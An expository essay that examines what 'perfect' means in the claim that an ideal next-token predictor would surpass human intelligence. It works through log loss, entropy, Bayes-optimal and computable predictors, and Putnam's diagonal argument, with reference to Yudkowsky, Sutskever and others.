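# What "perfect" means in claims about ideal next-token predictors

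## Next-token prediction and the claim about a perfect predictor

Next-token prediction is the task of assigning a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given what came before. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begin their training with this task, on trillions of words written almost entirely by humans. Several writers argue that a perfect predictor would have to be more intelligent than any human, because predicting what a person will write can be much harder than writing it. They reject the natural assumption that a system trained to predict human text could at best become as capable as the people who wrote it.

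Whether that follows depends largely on what "perfectly" means, which people who repeat the claim rarely specify. The word has several exact meanings, which require different things of a predictor and leave different amounts of unpredictability in the text. All of them rest on a small amount of probability theory.

### Tokens, prefixes and probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding is the usual way to build this vocabulary. It merges symbols that often appear next to each other. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the string "abcababc". The most common adjacent pair is "ab", so the procedure adds a new symbol d for it, and the string becomes "dcddc". Now "dc" is the most common pair, and replacing it with e gives "ede". The string has gone from eight symbols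 to three, and anyone with the vocabulary can recover the original. On internet text, the procedure starts with around a hundred characters and ends with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most of the common words are single tokens.

The prefix is the text that a predictor sees before the token it must predict. Real systems limit its length. One version of Meta's LLaMA-2 model takes up to 4,096 tokens, which is several pages of print, and later LLaMA models take up to 128,000. Given a prefix, the predictor outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these sum to one. When a chatbot writes, a separate step picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the predictor again.

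The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities. For example, the probability of "the cat sat" is the probability of "the", times the probability of "cat" after "the", times the probability of "sat" after "the cat". A predictor with the correct probability for every next token would therefore also have the correct probability for every text, from a recipe to a novel, so "only predicting the next word" understates the task.

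### Log loss and its floor

Log loss, the standard penalty for a prediction, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual next token. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if the logarithm is natural, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The loss is 1 bit for a token given probability 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and about 10 bits for 1/1000. It is zero if the predictor was certain of the right token and infinite if it gave that token probability zero. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total log loss over a document is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave the whole document.

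Training adjusts a model so that its average log loss falls. To see how far it can fall, suppose that text comes from a source with definite probabilities, so that after a given prefix the next token is *x* with true probability *p(x)*. What those probabilities are for real text is a matter of dispute, but the arithmetic needs only that they exist. If a predictor gives the tokens probabilities *q(x)*, its average log loss after that prefix splits into two sums:

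$$\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{q(x)} \;=\; \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)} \;+\; \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The sum that contains only *p* is the entropy of the next token. Its average over all prefixes is the conditional entropy, which is the average log loss that remains when a predictor gives every next token its true probability. The predictor cannot change this quantity. The sum that contains both *p* and *q* is the excess loss relative to a predictor that uses the true probabilities, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative. For any positive number *t*, ln *t* is at most *t* − 1, so the sum of *p* ln(*q*/*p*) is at most the sum of (*q* − *p*), which cannot exceed zero because probabilities sum to one. The excess loss is zero only if *q* equals *p* for every token.

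Average log loss is therefore conditional entropy plus excess loss. Baptista and colleagues derive the same split for sequences of any length. The training objective equals a constant, fixed by the text, plus one divergence for each position. More data and better hardware can shrink the divergences but don't change the constant.

For example, suppose only three tokens can follow the prefix "She ordered a cup of": "tea" with true probability 0.5, "coffee" with 0.25 and "soup" with 0.25. A predictor that uses these probabilities loses 1 bit half the time and 2 bits the other half, for an average of 1.5 bits. A predictor with no information beyond the three options gives each a probability of 1/3 and always loses log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits. The table also includes two predictors that give "tea" too high a probability.

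| Probabilities for tea, coffee, soup | Average log loss (bits) | Excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 (the true ones) | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.585 | 0.085 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.822 | 0.322 |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 3.829 | 2.329 |

The uniform guess is only 0.085 bits worse than the best possible prediction, but across 1,000 such tokens the difference adds up to about 85 bits. The uniform predictor therefore gives the text a probability about 2⁸⁵ times smaller than the best possible prediction does. The two overconfident predictors rank the options correctly, with "tea" on top, but still do worse than the uniform predictor.

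Figures like these depend on the unit of text. If the string "abcababc" carried 8 bits, that would be 1 bit per character but 2.67 bits per token after the merging described above. The total is the same either way, so a loss per token is hard to interpret without knowing how long the tokens are.

### An ideal predictor is often wrong

A predictor can be perfect without always naming the right token. In the cup example, the ideal predictor's single best guess is "tea", which is wrong half the time, and nothing in the prefix would let any other predictor do better. A predictor that put all its probability on "tea" would have infinite log loss the first time the customer wanted coffee. A predictor can name the right token every time only where the conditional entropy is zero, meaning that the prefix determines the next token.

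The best-known statement of the claim does not rely on that reading either. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) imagines a person who makes up the nonsense words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and a mind able enough to give "mongo" a probability of 20% after hearing the first three. That mind is still wrong four times in five. But its log loss on "mongo" is 2.3 bits, compared with 19.9 bits for a predictor that gave the word a probability of one in a million. The mind's ability therefore reduces the loss on that one word by more than 17 bits.

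Yudkowsky adds that the mind may also have read the person's entire social media history. That would give the mind more information, which is different from giving it more ability. On average, a longer prefix lowers the conditional entropy of the next word or leaves it unchanged, so the lowest average loss a predictor can achieve depends on the prefix as well as the text. A word that is nearly random to an ideal predictor given one sentence may be far more predictable to an ideal predictor given ten years of posts.

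### How writers have worded the claim

Yudkowsky's post, published in April 2023, is an edited version of some remarks on Twitter. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box with the job of predicting all the text on the internet, and being told to "assign as much probability mass to the next token as possible". He thinks the difficulty of this job is clearly not limited to the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of the text. For example, there is probably a list online in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a predictor that reads from left to right has to factor. Similarly, researchers writing the results section of a scientific paper can run the experiment and copy down what happened, but a predictor has to work out the results in advance. Yudkowsky concludes that it is "naked mathematical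 truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human.

The post uses the phrase "as much as possible" rather than "perfect", which leaves open what limits the predictor. The list of primes suggests an ideal with unlimited computation, though Yudkowsky grants that GPT will obviously not manage the larger primes. Elsewhere he treats limited computation as part of the difficulty. People spend hours or days crafting a text, while GPT-4 must predict each token in "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got". That constraint would not affect an unlimited predictor. The two examples therefore suggest different ideals, one that matches the true probabilities however much computation that takes and one that does as well as a fixed machine can. In the comments, readers tried to improve the comparison with humans by adding thresholds, so that predicting text well enough to function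 as a typical human is easier than predicting it perfectly or almost perfectly. This is clearer but still leaves "perfectly" undefined.

The post also reports a remark by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that learning to predict text is learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". Yudkowsky gives no source, but he was probably condensing a public conversation between Sutskever and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in March 2023. *AI Opener*, Nvidia's write-up of the conversation, quotes Sutskever as saying that a network that learns to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He was describing the first of two stages in OpenAI's training. In the second, people teach the model what they want from it. The claim about perfect predictors concerns only the first stage.

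A transcript of the same conversation, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), includes the condition, missing from the shorter versions, that the network learns about the underlying process in order to compress the statistical patterns in text "really well". Compression and prediction are the same thing here, because a predictor with an average log loss of 1.5 bits per token can, with a suitable code, store text in about 1.5 bits per token. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever rejected the view that prediction cannot take a system past human performance. He said one could ask a good enough network what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person exists. The network would get that insight from the data of regular people, he said, because to predict the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that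 token". He expected such a network to guess what the imaginary person would do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

Sutskever's terms, "well", "well enough" and "really well", all describe degree. His claim doesn't require an ideal predictor, and he doesn't say where improvement would stop or how low the loss must get before the understanding appears. His claim is an experienced engineer's expectation about what falling loss brings, which is a different kind of statement from "naked mathematical truth", although the two often appear together.

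Yudkowsky's last line is a denial that these systems are "simulators". He was presumably referring to a view popular on the same forum, that a trained predictor is like a set of physical laws that can simulate any person or situation a text describes. Proponents of this view define the ideal more precisely than he or Sutskever does. They say the training objective is Bayes-optimal inference, which means giving each continuation the exact probability it has, given the prefix, in the distribution the training text came from. "Perfect" then means matching the true probabilities, regardless of how much computation that takes, though nobody supposes that real networks have unlimited computation.

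In the summer of 2026, AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* restated the claim with an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors who do not understand a new disease record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever. They need no theory of the disease to record the fever, but a predictor that has read only as far as the cough needs something like one to expect it. The newsletter concludes that there is "no clear ceiling" on how smart such a system could get. However, log loss has a floor, and a predictor that has reached it gains nothing in training from further intelligence. How much ability a predictor needs to reach the floor depends on which floor is meant.

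### Three ideals and their classes

Three definitions cover what these writers seem to mean, and each picks out a different ideal.

- **Matching the true distribution.** The Bayes-optimal predictor gives each next token its true probability given the prefix, whatever computing that takes.
- **The best that any program could do.** This ideal does as well as any computable predictor, meaning one that some computer program carries out in finite time, however long.
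- **The best within a limited amount of computing.** The budget-optimal predictor has the lowest expected log loss among all predictors within a stated compute budget, which limits their size, their steps per token, or both.

Each definition compares a predictor with a class of rivals and counts as irreducible any loss that no member of the class can remove. In the cup example, if every member of the class must give the three options equal probability, the lowest loss in that class is 1.585 bits. The extra 0.085 bits are irreducible for that class, but a predictor that can give the options their true, unequal probabilities removes them. Baptista and colleagues likewise state that minimising the training objective recovers the true probabilities if the family of models is rich enough to contain them.

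Enlarging a class of predictors can lower its loss floor but never raise it. The floor for all predictors is the conditional entropy. The floor for computable predictors is at least that high, and the floor for predictors within a budget is at least as high as the floor for computable ones. Calling two bits per token of a model's loss "irreducible" could therefore mean that the next token is partly random, or only that predicting it better would take a larger model.

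## Perfect as matching the true distribution of text

The most demanding definition of "perfect" requires a predictor to match the true distribution of text exactly. This Bayes-optimal predictor is the ideal even if no computer program could match the distribution exactly.

### Why no predictor has a lower expected loss

The earlier argument about excess loss covered a single prefix, and the step to all text is short. Let *P(h)* be the probability that the prefix *h* comes up, *p(x|h)* the true probability that token *x* follows it, and *q(x|h)* the probability that a rival predictor gives to *x*. The rival's expected log loss minus that of the Bayes-optimal predictor is

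$$\sum_h P(h)\,\sum_x p(x\mid h)\log\frac{p(x\mid h)}{q(x\mid h)}$$

The inner sum is the rival's excess loss after *h*. Both it and *P(h)* are at least zero, so the total cannot be negative and no predictor has a lower expected log loss. A rival with the same expected loss must give the true probabilities after every prefix that can occur, but it can give any probabilities after prefixes that the source never produces.

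The proof can treat each prefix separately because the predictors being compared include every possible way of assigning probabilities to next tokens. Predictions after one prefix can therefore improve without getting worse after any other. A neural network uses the same weights for all prefixes, so improving its predictions after one prefix can worsen them after another.

The result is about average loss, so another predictor can still have a lower loss on a particular text. On a day when every customer in the earlier cup example orders tea, a predictor that gave "tea" 0.8 loses 0.32 bits per order, while the ideal predictor loses 1 bit. But large advantages are rare. The other predictor's probability for a document, divided by the document's true probability, averages at most 1, because its probabilities for all documents add up to 1. A 10-bit advantage means this ratio is 1,024, and a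 ratio that is never negative and averages at most 1 can be that large with probability at most 1/1,024. Likewise, the probability of an advantage of 20 bits or more is at most about one in a million.

If someone has specified the source completely, the true probabilities are a matter of calculation. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) covers a source of this kind, a probabilistic grammar. The grammar starts from a root symbol and expands each symbol into two or three others, with fixed probabilities, until it reaches the tokens. To predict the last token of a string, the ideal predictor takes each candidate in turn and adds up the probabilities of all the expansions that produce the observed tokens followed by that candidate. It then divides by the sum over all candidates. If three candidates have totals of 0.006,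 0.003 and 0.001, their true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. (The paper reserves the term "Bayes-optimal" for the single most probable token, here the first. In the sense used here, the Bayes-optimal predictor outputs all three numbers.)

Nobody has such a grammar for the web. For web text, "the true probability of the next word" could mean at least four things, and these meanings differ most for a document that someone wrote once and nobody repeated.

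### Frequencies in existing text

One way to define the true distribution is by counting over all the text that exists. The true probability of a token after a prefix is then the share of that prefix's appearances in which the token comes next. If "a cup of" appears a million times and "tea" follows 300,000 times, the probability of "tea" is 0.3. Training comes close to this definition, because Baptista and colleagues use large internet corpora to define the training objective. A network with the lowest possible training loss would reproduce the frequencies in its corpus.

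Counting works for short prefixes but not for long ones. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary of a large model at 30,000 to 100,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 30,000 allows 8.1 × 10¹⁷ strings of four tokens, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens can contain at most about one in 80,000 of them. Most of those strings are gibberish, but even the sensible strings of thirty tokens far outnumber all those that people have ever written. A long prefix from an original document therefore occurs once, so the token that followed it has a relative frequency of 1 and the conditional entropy is zero.

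Suppose one of a trillion documents is picked at random and a perfect predictor has to predict its text. The predictor's total log loss over the document averages log₂ of a trillion, or about 40 bits, whether the documents are tweets or novels. For a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is 0.0004 bits per token. Nearly all of the loss comes in the opening words, before the predictor has enough text to identify the document.

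A lookup table is a perfect predictor under this definition. It stores the documents, finds the ones that begin with the prefix and outputs the frequencies of the tokens that follow. It can predict a doctor's notes without a theory of the disease and complete a list of primes without factoring anything. It also fails on new documents, because the frequency of a token after a prefix that has never occurred is zero divided by zero. If the definition covered all text that people will ever write, a lookup table would still be perfect, but someone would need the text in advance to build it.

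### A random process behind the web

Statisticians usually treat data as a sample. On this view, a random process produces documents, the web is one set of draws from it, and a token's true probability is the probability that the process would produce it next. Writers who describe training as Bayes-optimal inference over the distribution that the text came from seem to have this meaning in mind. A document written once could have turned out differently, so the next token after a long prefix has real entropy, even though only one token followed that prefix in the data.

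Researchers who prove theorems about language models often write such a process down. Kong and colleagues assume that each document begins with the random choice of a hidden context, such as "friends in a bar". Each candidate for the next token then gets two scores. The first depends only on the last few tokens and is calculated the same way in every document. It makes "Yesterday, the weather was" likely to continue with "nice" or "bad" rather than "cat". The second also depends on the hidden context. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of the sum of its scores. If the bar context adds 2 to the score of "beer" and nothing to the score of "menu", it multiplies the probability of "beer" relative to "menu" by e², or about 7.4.

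The predictor has to infer the hidden context from the words, so predicting well involves working out what kind of document it is reading. *I Predict Therefore I Am* assumes a similar process, in which hidden concepts generate the tokens. It proves that, under mild conditions, the internal representations a model learns from next-token prediction approximate the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text.

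These theorems hold for the processes their authors assumed. Kong and colleagues say their process is not meant for generating text. It keeps the scores within fixed bounds, so it cannot give most tokens the negligible probabilities they have in real text.

Nobody knows the process that generated the text on the web, and the text doesn't determine it. Corielli (2026) points out in *The Need for an External Observer* that a training corpus consists of texts people actually wrote, and that the probabilities behind them are never visible. Suppose one process produces a particular 1,000-token essay with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1 bit per token, and a second process is certain to produce it. The essay is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable under the second. If fit to existing text were the only test, the best process would always be one that was certain to produce exactly that text, which is the lookup table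 again.

To rule it out, one has to assume that new documents come from the same process and differ from the old ones. Estimating the process's probabilities from a corpus also requires assuming ergodicity, which means that averages over one long sample approach the averages of the process. Corielli doubts that archives of human writing are more than partly ergodic, because they mix many periods and kinds of text.

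### Physical chance

A third meaning comes from physics. The chance of an event is the probability that the laws of nature assign to it, given the complete state of the world beforehand. If the laws are deterministic, every chance is 0 or 1, and text has no entropy. On most interpretations of quantum mechanics, some events have chances in between, but we don't know how much that randomness affects which word a person writes.

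This definition applies even to a document written only once, because at each word there was a definite chance that the writer would choose it, even if nobody was ever in the same position again. These chances change over time. An hour before a football match, the chance that the next day's report will contain "home win" may be 60%, and once the home team has won it is close to 100%. The ideal prediction therefore depends on which moment the predictor starts from.

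The larger difficulty is that physical chance alone doesn't define a Bayes-optimal predictor of text. The chances depend on the full state of the world, including the writer's brain, the notes on the desk and the result of the experiment, but the predictor has only the text. To predict from a prefix, it has to average over all the states of the world in which someone would have written that prefix, and each state needs a weight. Laws that describe how one state leads to the next don't supply these weights. The weights have to come from a random process that produces worlds or from somebody's beliefs about which worlds are likely.

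### Rational credence

The last meaning treats probability as a degree of belief, or credence, rather than a feature of the world. A rational reasoner starts with a prior, the credences it holds before seeing any evidence, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The true probability of the next token is then the credence the reasoner ought to have after reading the prefix. This meaning applies without difficulty to a document written only once, since people can have sensible degrees of belief about events that happen once.

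But the ideal now depends on the prior. Suppose a café is either a tea house, where 80% of orders are for tea, or a coffee house, where 20% are. One reasoner thinks the two are equally likely, and another is 90% sure that it is a tea house. Both read that the first customer ordered tea. By Bayes' rule, the first reasoner becomes 80% confident that it is a tea house and the second 97%, so they give "tea" probabilities of 0.68 and 0.78 for the next order. Both have reasoned perfectly, so both match the true distribution if it is defined as rational credence, but at least one is wrong if it is defined as a fact about the café.

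The optimality proof still holds when the probabilities come from the reasoner's own prior, but it then shows only that the reasoner should expect no other predictor to do better, though one still might. How well the reasoner predicts an unknown source depends on which sources the prior gives weight to, and a prior broad enough to cover every computable source leads to the definition based on computer programs.

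### The ideal depends on what the predictor receives

Whichever meaning one chooses, the ideal also depends on what information the predictor may use. Additional information lowers the conditional entropy by its mutual information with the next token, which is the average improvement, in bits, in the best possible prediction. A misleading fact can still make a particular prediction worse.

In the narrowest case, the predictor sees only a window of recent tokens. Its best prediction is the average of the true next-token probabilities over all prefixes that end in those tokens, weighted by how often each prefix occurs. Kong and colleagues give the example of a story in which people go to a bar, meet friends they haven't seen for a long time and order something. Given the whole story, "beer" and "cocktail" are likely continuations. Given only the last few words, "three course menu" is also possible.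 The added loss is irreducible for predictors with the short window, but not for predictors that see the whole prefix.

The drop can be much steeper in mathematical text. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) takes a sentence from Hartshorne's textbook on algebraic geometry and hides a token. A mathematician can tell from the paragraph that the token is almost certainly the name of a point, but not which point. Someone who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be nearly certain. If the paragraph left six points equally likely, the entropy would be log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits. If the previous page raised one of them to 99% and left the rest equally likely, the entropy would fall to about 0.1 bits. The ideal predictor would still need the information on the previous page, but it could work out part of the geometry by reasoning.

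A perfect predictor doesn't need to keep everything it reads. Statisticians call a summary sufficient for a purpose if it keeps everything relevant to that purpose. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) defines a summary of the prefix as sufficient for prediction if the exact next-token probabilities can be calculated from it. It proves that a predictor with such a summary reaches the lowest possible loss, and that no summary of any size can do better. If each token in a source depends only on the one before, the last token is a sufficient summary. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) shows that if two prefixes have the same summary but different true next-token probabilities, the summary cannot be sufficient for both. A summary that is sufficient for the next token may not be sufficient for later ones. For example, the buyer's name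 on page one of a contract may be irrelevant to the next word but essential fifty pages later.

The training corpus is another kind of information. If documents were produced independently and a predictor already had the exact probabilities of the process that produced them, the corpus would not help it predict a new one. Real documents are not independent, because many describe the same events. If two newspapers report the same match, a predictor that has one report can give the correct score a high probability in the other. Perfect prediction of the second report requires only a good memory if the ideal predictor has the first, and otherwise requires the ability to forecast football.

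### Chance and ignorance

Much of what shapes a text is in no document at all. People write under the influence of facts, goals, beliefs and physical circumstances that they often don't mention. Let *X* be the next token, *h* the prefix and *Z* the unstated circumstances. The conditional entropy, averaged over prefixes, then splits in two:

$$H(X\mid h)=H(X\mid h,Z)+I(X;Z\mid h)$$

The first term is the entropy that remains even if the predictor knows the circumstances. The second is the mutual information between the circumstances and the next token, which is the loss due to not knowing them. How much of the loss counts as chance depends on what *Z* includes. If *Z* is the whole state of a deterministic world, the first term is zero and all the loss is due to ignorance. If *Z* includes only the author's name, some of the first term is due to ignorance of other things.

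Corielli uses a simple source to show how an ideal predictor can be wrong solely because it lacks information. The source produces zeros and ones and has two hidden regimes, each of which tends to persist. In one, the symbols strictly alternate. In the other, each symbol is a fair coin toss. A predictor given only the symbols calculates the probability *π* that the alternating regime is in force, and gives the symbol that would continue the alternation a probability of (1 + *π*)/2. If *π* is 0.9 after a run of alternating symbols, that probability is 0.95.

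If the coin regime is in force and the symbols have alternated by chance, the right probability is 0.5, and the ideal predictor is badly overconfident. Its forecast has an entropy of 0.29 bits, while the coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Corielli calls this difference a "sufficiency gap". The predictor has made no mistake, and neither more training nor a larger model would help, because the text doesn't establish which regime is in force.

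The average log losses at *π* = 0.9 show how much knowing that fact improves prediction. Corielli also considers a signal about the hidden regime, such as a retrieved document or a tool's output, and the table includes a signal that is right 80% of the time.

| What the predictor has | Loss if alternating (bits) | Loss if coin (bits) | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it gives each symbol 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
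| The earlier symbols | 0.07 | 2.20 | 0.29 |
| The earlier symbols and the 80% signal | 0.06 | 1.80 | 0.24 |
| The earlier symbols and the regime | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

Of the 0.29 bits that the ideal text-only predictor loses, 0.10 comes from chance and 0.19 from not knowing the regime. The signal reduces the second part. When it correctly indicates the coin regime, the probability of the alternating regime falls only from 90% to 69%, because the earlier evidence is stronger. Corielli proves that such a signal reverses the odds only if its reliability exceeds *π*, and that the gap closes completely only if the signal is perfect. The predictor must also have learned what the signal means. Adjusting the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's choices are, doesn't close the gap either, because it adds no information about the regime.

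The description of the text-only ideal as misleading rests on Corielli's theorem, which considers only the occasions when the coin regime is in force. Over all occasions with the same history, the alternating symbol comes next 95% of the time, which is the probability the predictor gives it, and no predictor with the same text could do better. A predictor can therefore match the true distribution of text and still be a poor guide to the situation behind a particular text. The claim that a perfect predictor of text would recover the reality behind it needs an argument that the text determines that reality.

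Cheng and Cotterell (2026) reach a similar limit for meaning in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*. When a builder shouts "Slab!", the word means a slab, but the builder means that a coworker should bring one. They split the uncertainty about what a speaker means, given the words alone, into a part that only context can resolve and a part that remains even in context. From this they derive an upper limit on how often any system that has only the words can recover the intended meaning. If the words leave exactly four equally likely meanings, the limit is one time in four. The limit applies even to a perfect learner with infinite data. They report that tests on artificial languages, Mandarin sentences that leave out pronouns, and descriptions of colours support the theory.

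Their limit concerns meaning and doesn't carry over directly to next-token prediction. A difference in meaning that never affects any later word doesn't affect a predictor's loss. A difference that does affect later words may become clear as the text goes on, for example when the coworker answers the builder. The next-token objective therefore rewards inferring intentions only to the extent that they affect the text.

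### The made-up word under each meaning

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that may have read the speaker's social media history and gives the made-up word "mongo" a probability of 20%. How well this prediction matches the true probability depends on which meaning of "true probability" is used.

If the true distribution is the frequency of words in existing text, 20% is far too low for "mongo". The three nonsense words before it exist in that spelling because Yudkowsky published the example, and "mongo" follows them in his post and wherever others quote it. A lookup table would give "mongo" a probability of 1 without any insight into anyone.

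If a random process produces speakers and their inventions, the right probability for the next invention depends on how much the speaker's history reveals about it. Suppose it reveals nothing, and the speaker is equally likely to say any of 30,000 pronounceable words. The true probability of "mongo" is then 1 in 30,000, and the ideal predictor loses 14.9 bits when the word comes up. A predictor that gave it 20% would lose only 2.3 bits then, but it would be worse overall, because taking that 20% from the other words adds about 0.32 bits to its loss whenever one of them comes up. So predicting 20% is evidence of a superior mind only if the true probability, given the posts, is near 20%, as the example assumes.

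The assumption could hold if, for example, the mind is 50% sure who is speaking and thinks this person would say "mongo" 40% of the time, which multiplies out to 20%. Yudkowsky considers working out exactly who is talking a hard inference problem, harder than making up the word. The speaker's identity plays the same role here as the hidden context in the bar example.

If the true probability is a physical chance, it depends on the moment. Just before the speaker opens their mouth, the state of their brain may already make "mongo" almost certain, and 20% would again be too low. A year earlier, the chance might be tiny. Social media posts don't determine the brain state or its history, so a predictor can't get the physical chance at either time from them. If the true probability is a rational credence, it may be 20% for one prior and 2% for another.

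The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit agrees with Yudkowsky that the difficulty of predicting text doesn't stop at human-level intelligence, but objects to this argument for it. He says a predictor can often reproduce systematic errors by imitating the process behind them, while he compares predicting random errors to predicting lottery numbers. He thinks giving "mongo" a 20% probability would take so much data and computing that no superintelligence worth reasoning about could do it. He expects a smart but limited mind to spend little effort on a string that the speaker has announced as random.

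The lottery comparison fits some inventions. A draw of six numbers from 49 has about 14 million equally likely outcomes, so a Bayes-optimal predictor that has only the text before the draw loses 23.7 bits on it, and greater intelligence would not reduce that loss. But people are poor at being random. They favour certain sounds and repeat themselves, and a word that seems arbitrary to the speaker may be heavily influenced by a name they read that morning. Some of the 14.9 bits could therefore be predictable from a longer history, while the rest would be unpredictable even from everything the speaker ever wrote. Neither Yudkowsky nor Kulveit offers evidence about how large each part is.

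## Perfect as the best that any computer program could do

Another definition of "perfect" compares a predictor only with rivals that a computer could run, given unlimited time and memory. A computable predictor is a program that takes any prefix and a requested precision and returns the probability of each possible next token to within that precision. The program must finish for every prefix, which is a real restriction because many programs run forever on some inputs and no general method can tell which ones. On the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, computable predictors include every prediction method that a person could follow by exact rules.

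### When the source is known

If the true distribution is known and a program can calculate the probability of any text under it, the program can find next-token probabilities by division. For example, if a document begins "She ordered a cup of" with probability 0.0004 and "She ordered a cup of tea" with probability 0.0002, then "tea" has probability 0.5 after that prefix. The division fails only for prefixes with probability zero, which never occur. The Bayes-optimal predictor for such a source is therefore computable, so it is also the best that any program could do. This also holds for Yudkowsky's list of primes. A program can factor a 600-digit number by trying every possible divisor, and although it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe, this definition ignores running time.

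If documents have a maximum length, a program can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss even when no program can calculate the true distribution. There are finitely many prefixes, so a program can store a table of next-token probabilities for all of them. Suppose the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens and the table rounds every probability up to nine decimal places, then rescales each set so that it sums to one. The rounding adds less than 0.00005 bits per token to the loss, and more decimal places would make the increase as small as one likes. For documents of up to 1,000 tokens the table would have about 10⁴⁴⁷⁷ rows, but a program can be any finite size. The loss floor for computable predictors of such documents is therefore the same as the floor for all predictors.

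Computability does conflict with one meaning of "true probability". If it means ideal credence, and an ideal reasoner is certain of every truth of arithmetic, then no program can calculate the reasoner's credences. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove the stronger result that no formula of arithmetic can even define them. Such a formula would also define truth in arithmetic, since the true sentences would be exactly those with credence 1, and the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can do that. If the credences are based on what can be proved instead of what is true, a formula can define them, but programs still cannot calculate them. No program could therefore correctly predict every label in an endless list of arithmetic statements marked true or false, though some program could do so for a finite list, because it could contain a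 table of the right answers.

These tables show only that a good program exists, because nobody has the true distribution of text needed to fill one in. Apart from endless sequences, computability matters only when a predictor has to learn an unknown source from the text itself. In that case, the ideal would be a single program that eventually predicts any source about as well as the best program for that source.

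### The diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no such program exists. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define mathematically how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam treated Carnap's project as a design for a "cleverest possible" learning machine, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018). Such a machine would have to be computable and eventually pick up any pattern that a program can generate. Putnam showed that no machine can meet both conditions.

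The proof takes an arbitrary computable predictor of zeros and ones and builds a sequence that defeats it. Run the predictor on the empty sequence, see which bit gets the lower probability, and make that the first bit. Then run the predictor on this one-bit sequence and make the second bit whichever now gets the lower probability. Continue forever, choosing zero when the two are equal. These instructions amount to a program, so the sequence is computable, and another program can predict it perfectly by following the same instructions. The original predictor, however, gives every bit that comes a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit each time. (If the predictor's probabilities are available only as approximations, the loss can fall short of 1 bit by a margin as small as one likes.)

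For example, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the probability that the next bit is a one by adding 1 to the number of ones so far, then dividing by the number of bits so far plus 2.

| Bits so far | Predictor's probability of a one | Next bit | Loss on that bit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
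| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

The result is 010101 and so on forever, which almost anyone could continue. Laplace's rule does worse on it than a coin toss, because it counts ones and zeros but ignores their order. A predictor that also checked for alternation would handle this sequence, but the construction would then produce a different sequence that defeats the improved predictor.

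Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a version for predictors that name a single next bit. Legg makes each bit the opposite of the predictor's guess, so every guess is wrong. If the predictor guesses randomly, a program can estimate the probability of each guess as closely as it likes and choose the less likely one as the next bit, which leaves the predictor with a success rate not significantly above one half.

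Putnam thought that human science escapes this argument. Scientists propose theories over time, and a method that always uses the earliest proposed theory still consistent with the data will settle on the true one, provided somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg argues that this method has the same problem as Carnap's. Any program that lists computable patterns leaves some out, so a computable version of the method will fail on those. The method may succeed if the proposals come from human creativity that no program could replace, but then it is not a program.

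### Strong predictors are complex

The diagonal argument also limits what a short program can learn. Legg defines the complexity of a sequence as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and defines the complexity of a predictor the same way. Changing the programming language changes all these lengths by at most a fixed amount.

The program that builds a sequence to defeat a predictor consists of the predictor and a few fixed instructions. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is at most slightly more complex than the predictor itself. Legg concludes that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have complexity of at least about *n*. He counts a sequence as learned if the predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The result holds even if the predictor has unlimited computing time.

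Legg also shows that a complexity slightly above *n* is enough. His predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and uses one whose output matches the sequence so far. The predictor can't wait for every program, because some will stop producing output. Legg builds in the number of programs that never stop producing output, which takes about *n* bits to write down. The predictor waits until that many programs have produced enough bits and ignores the rest.

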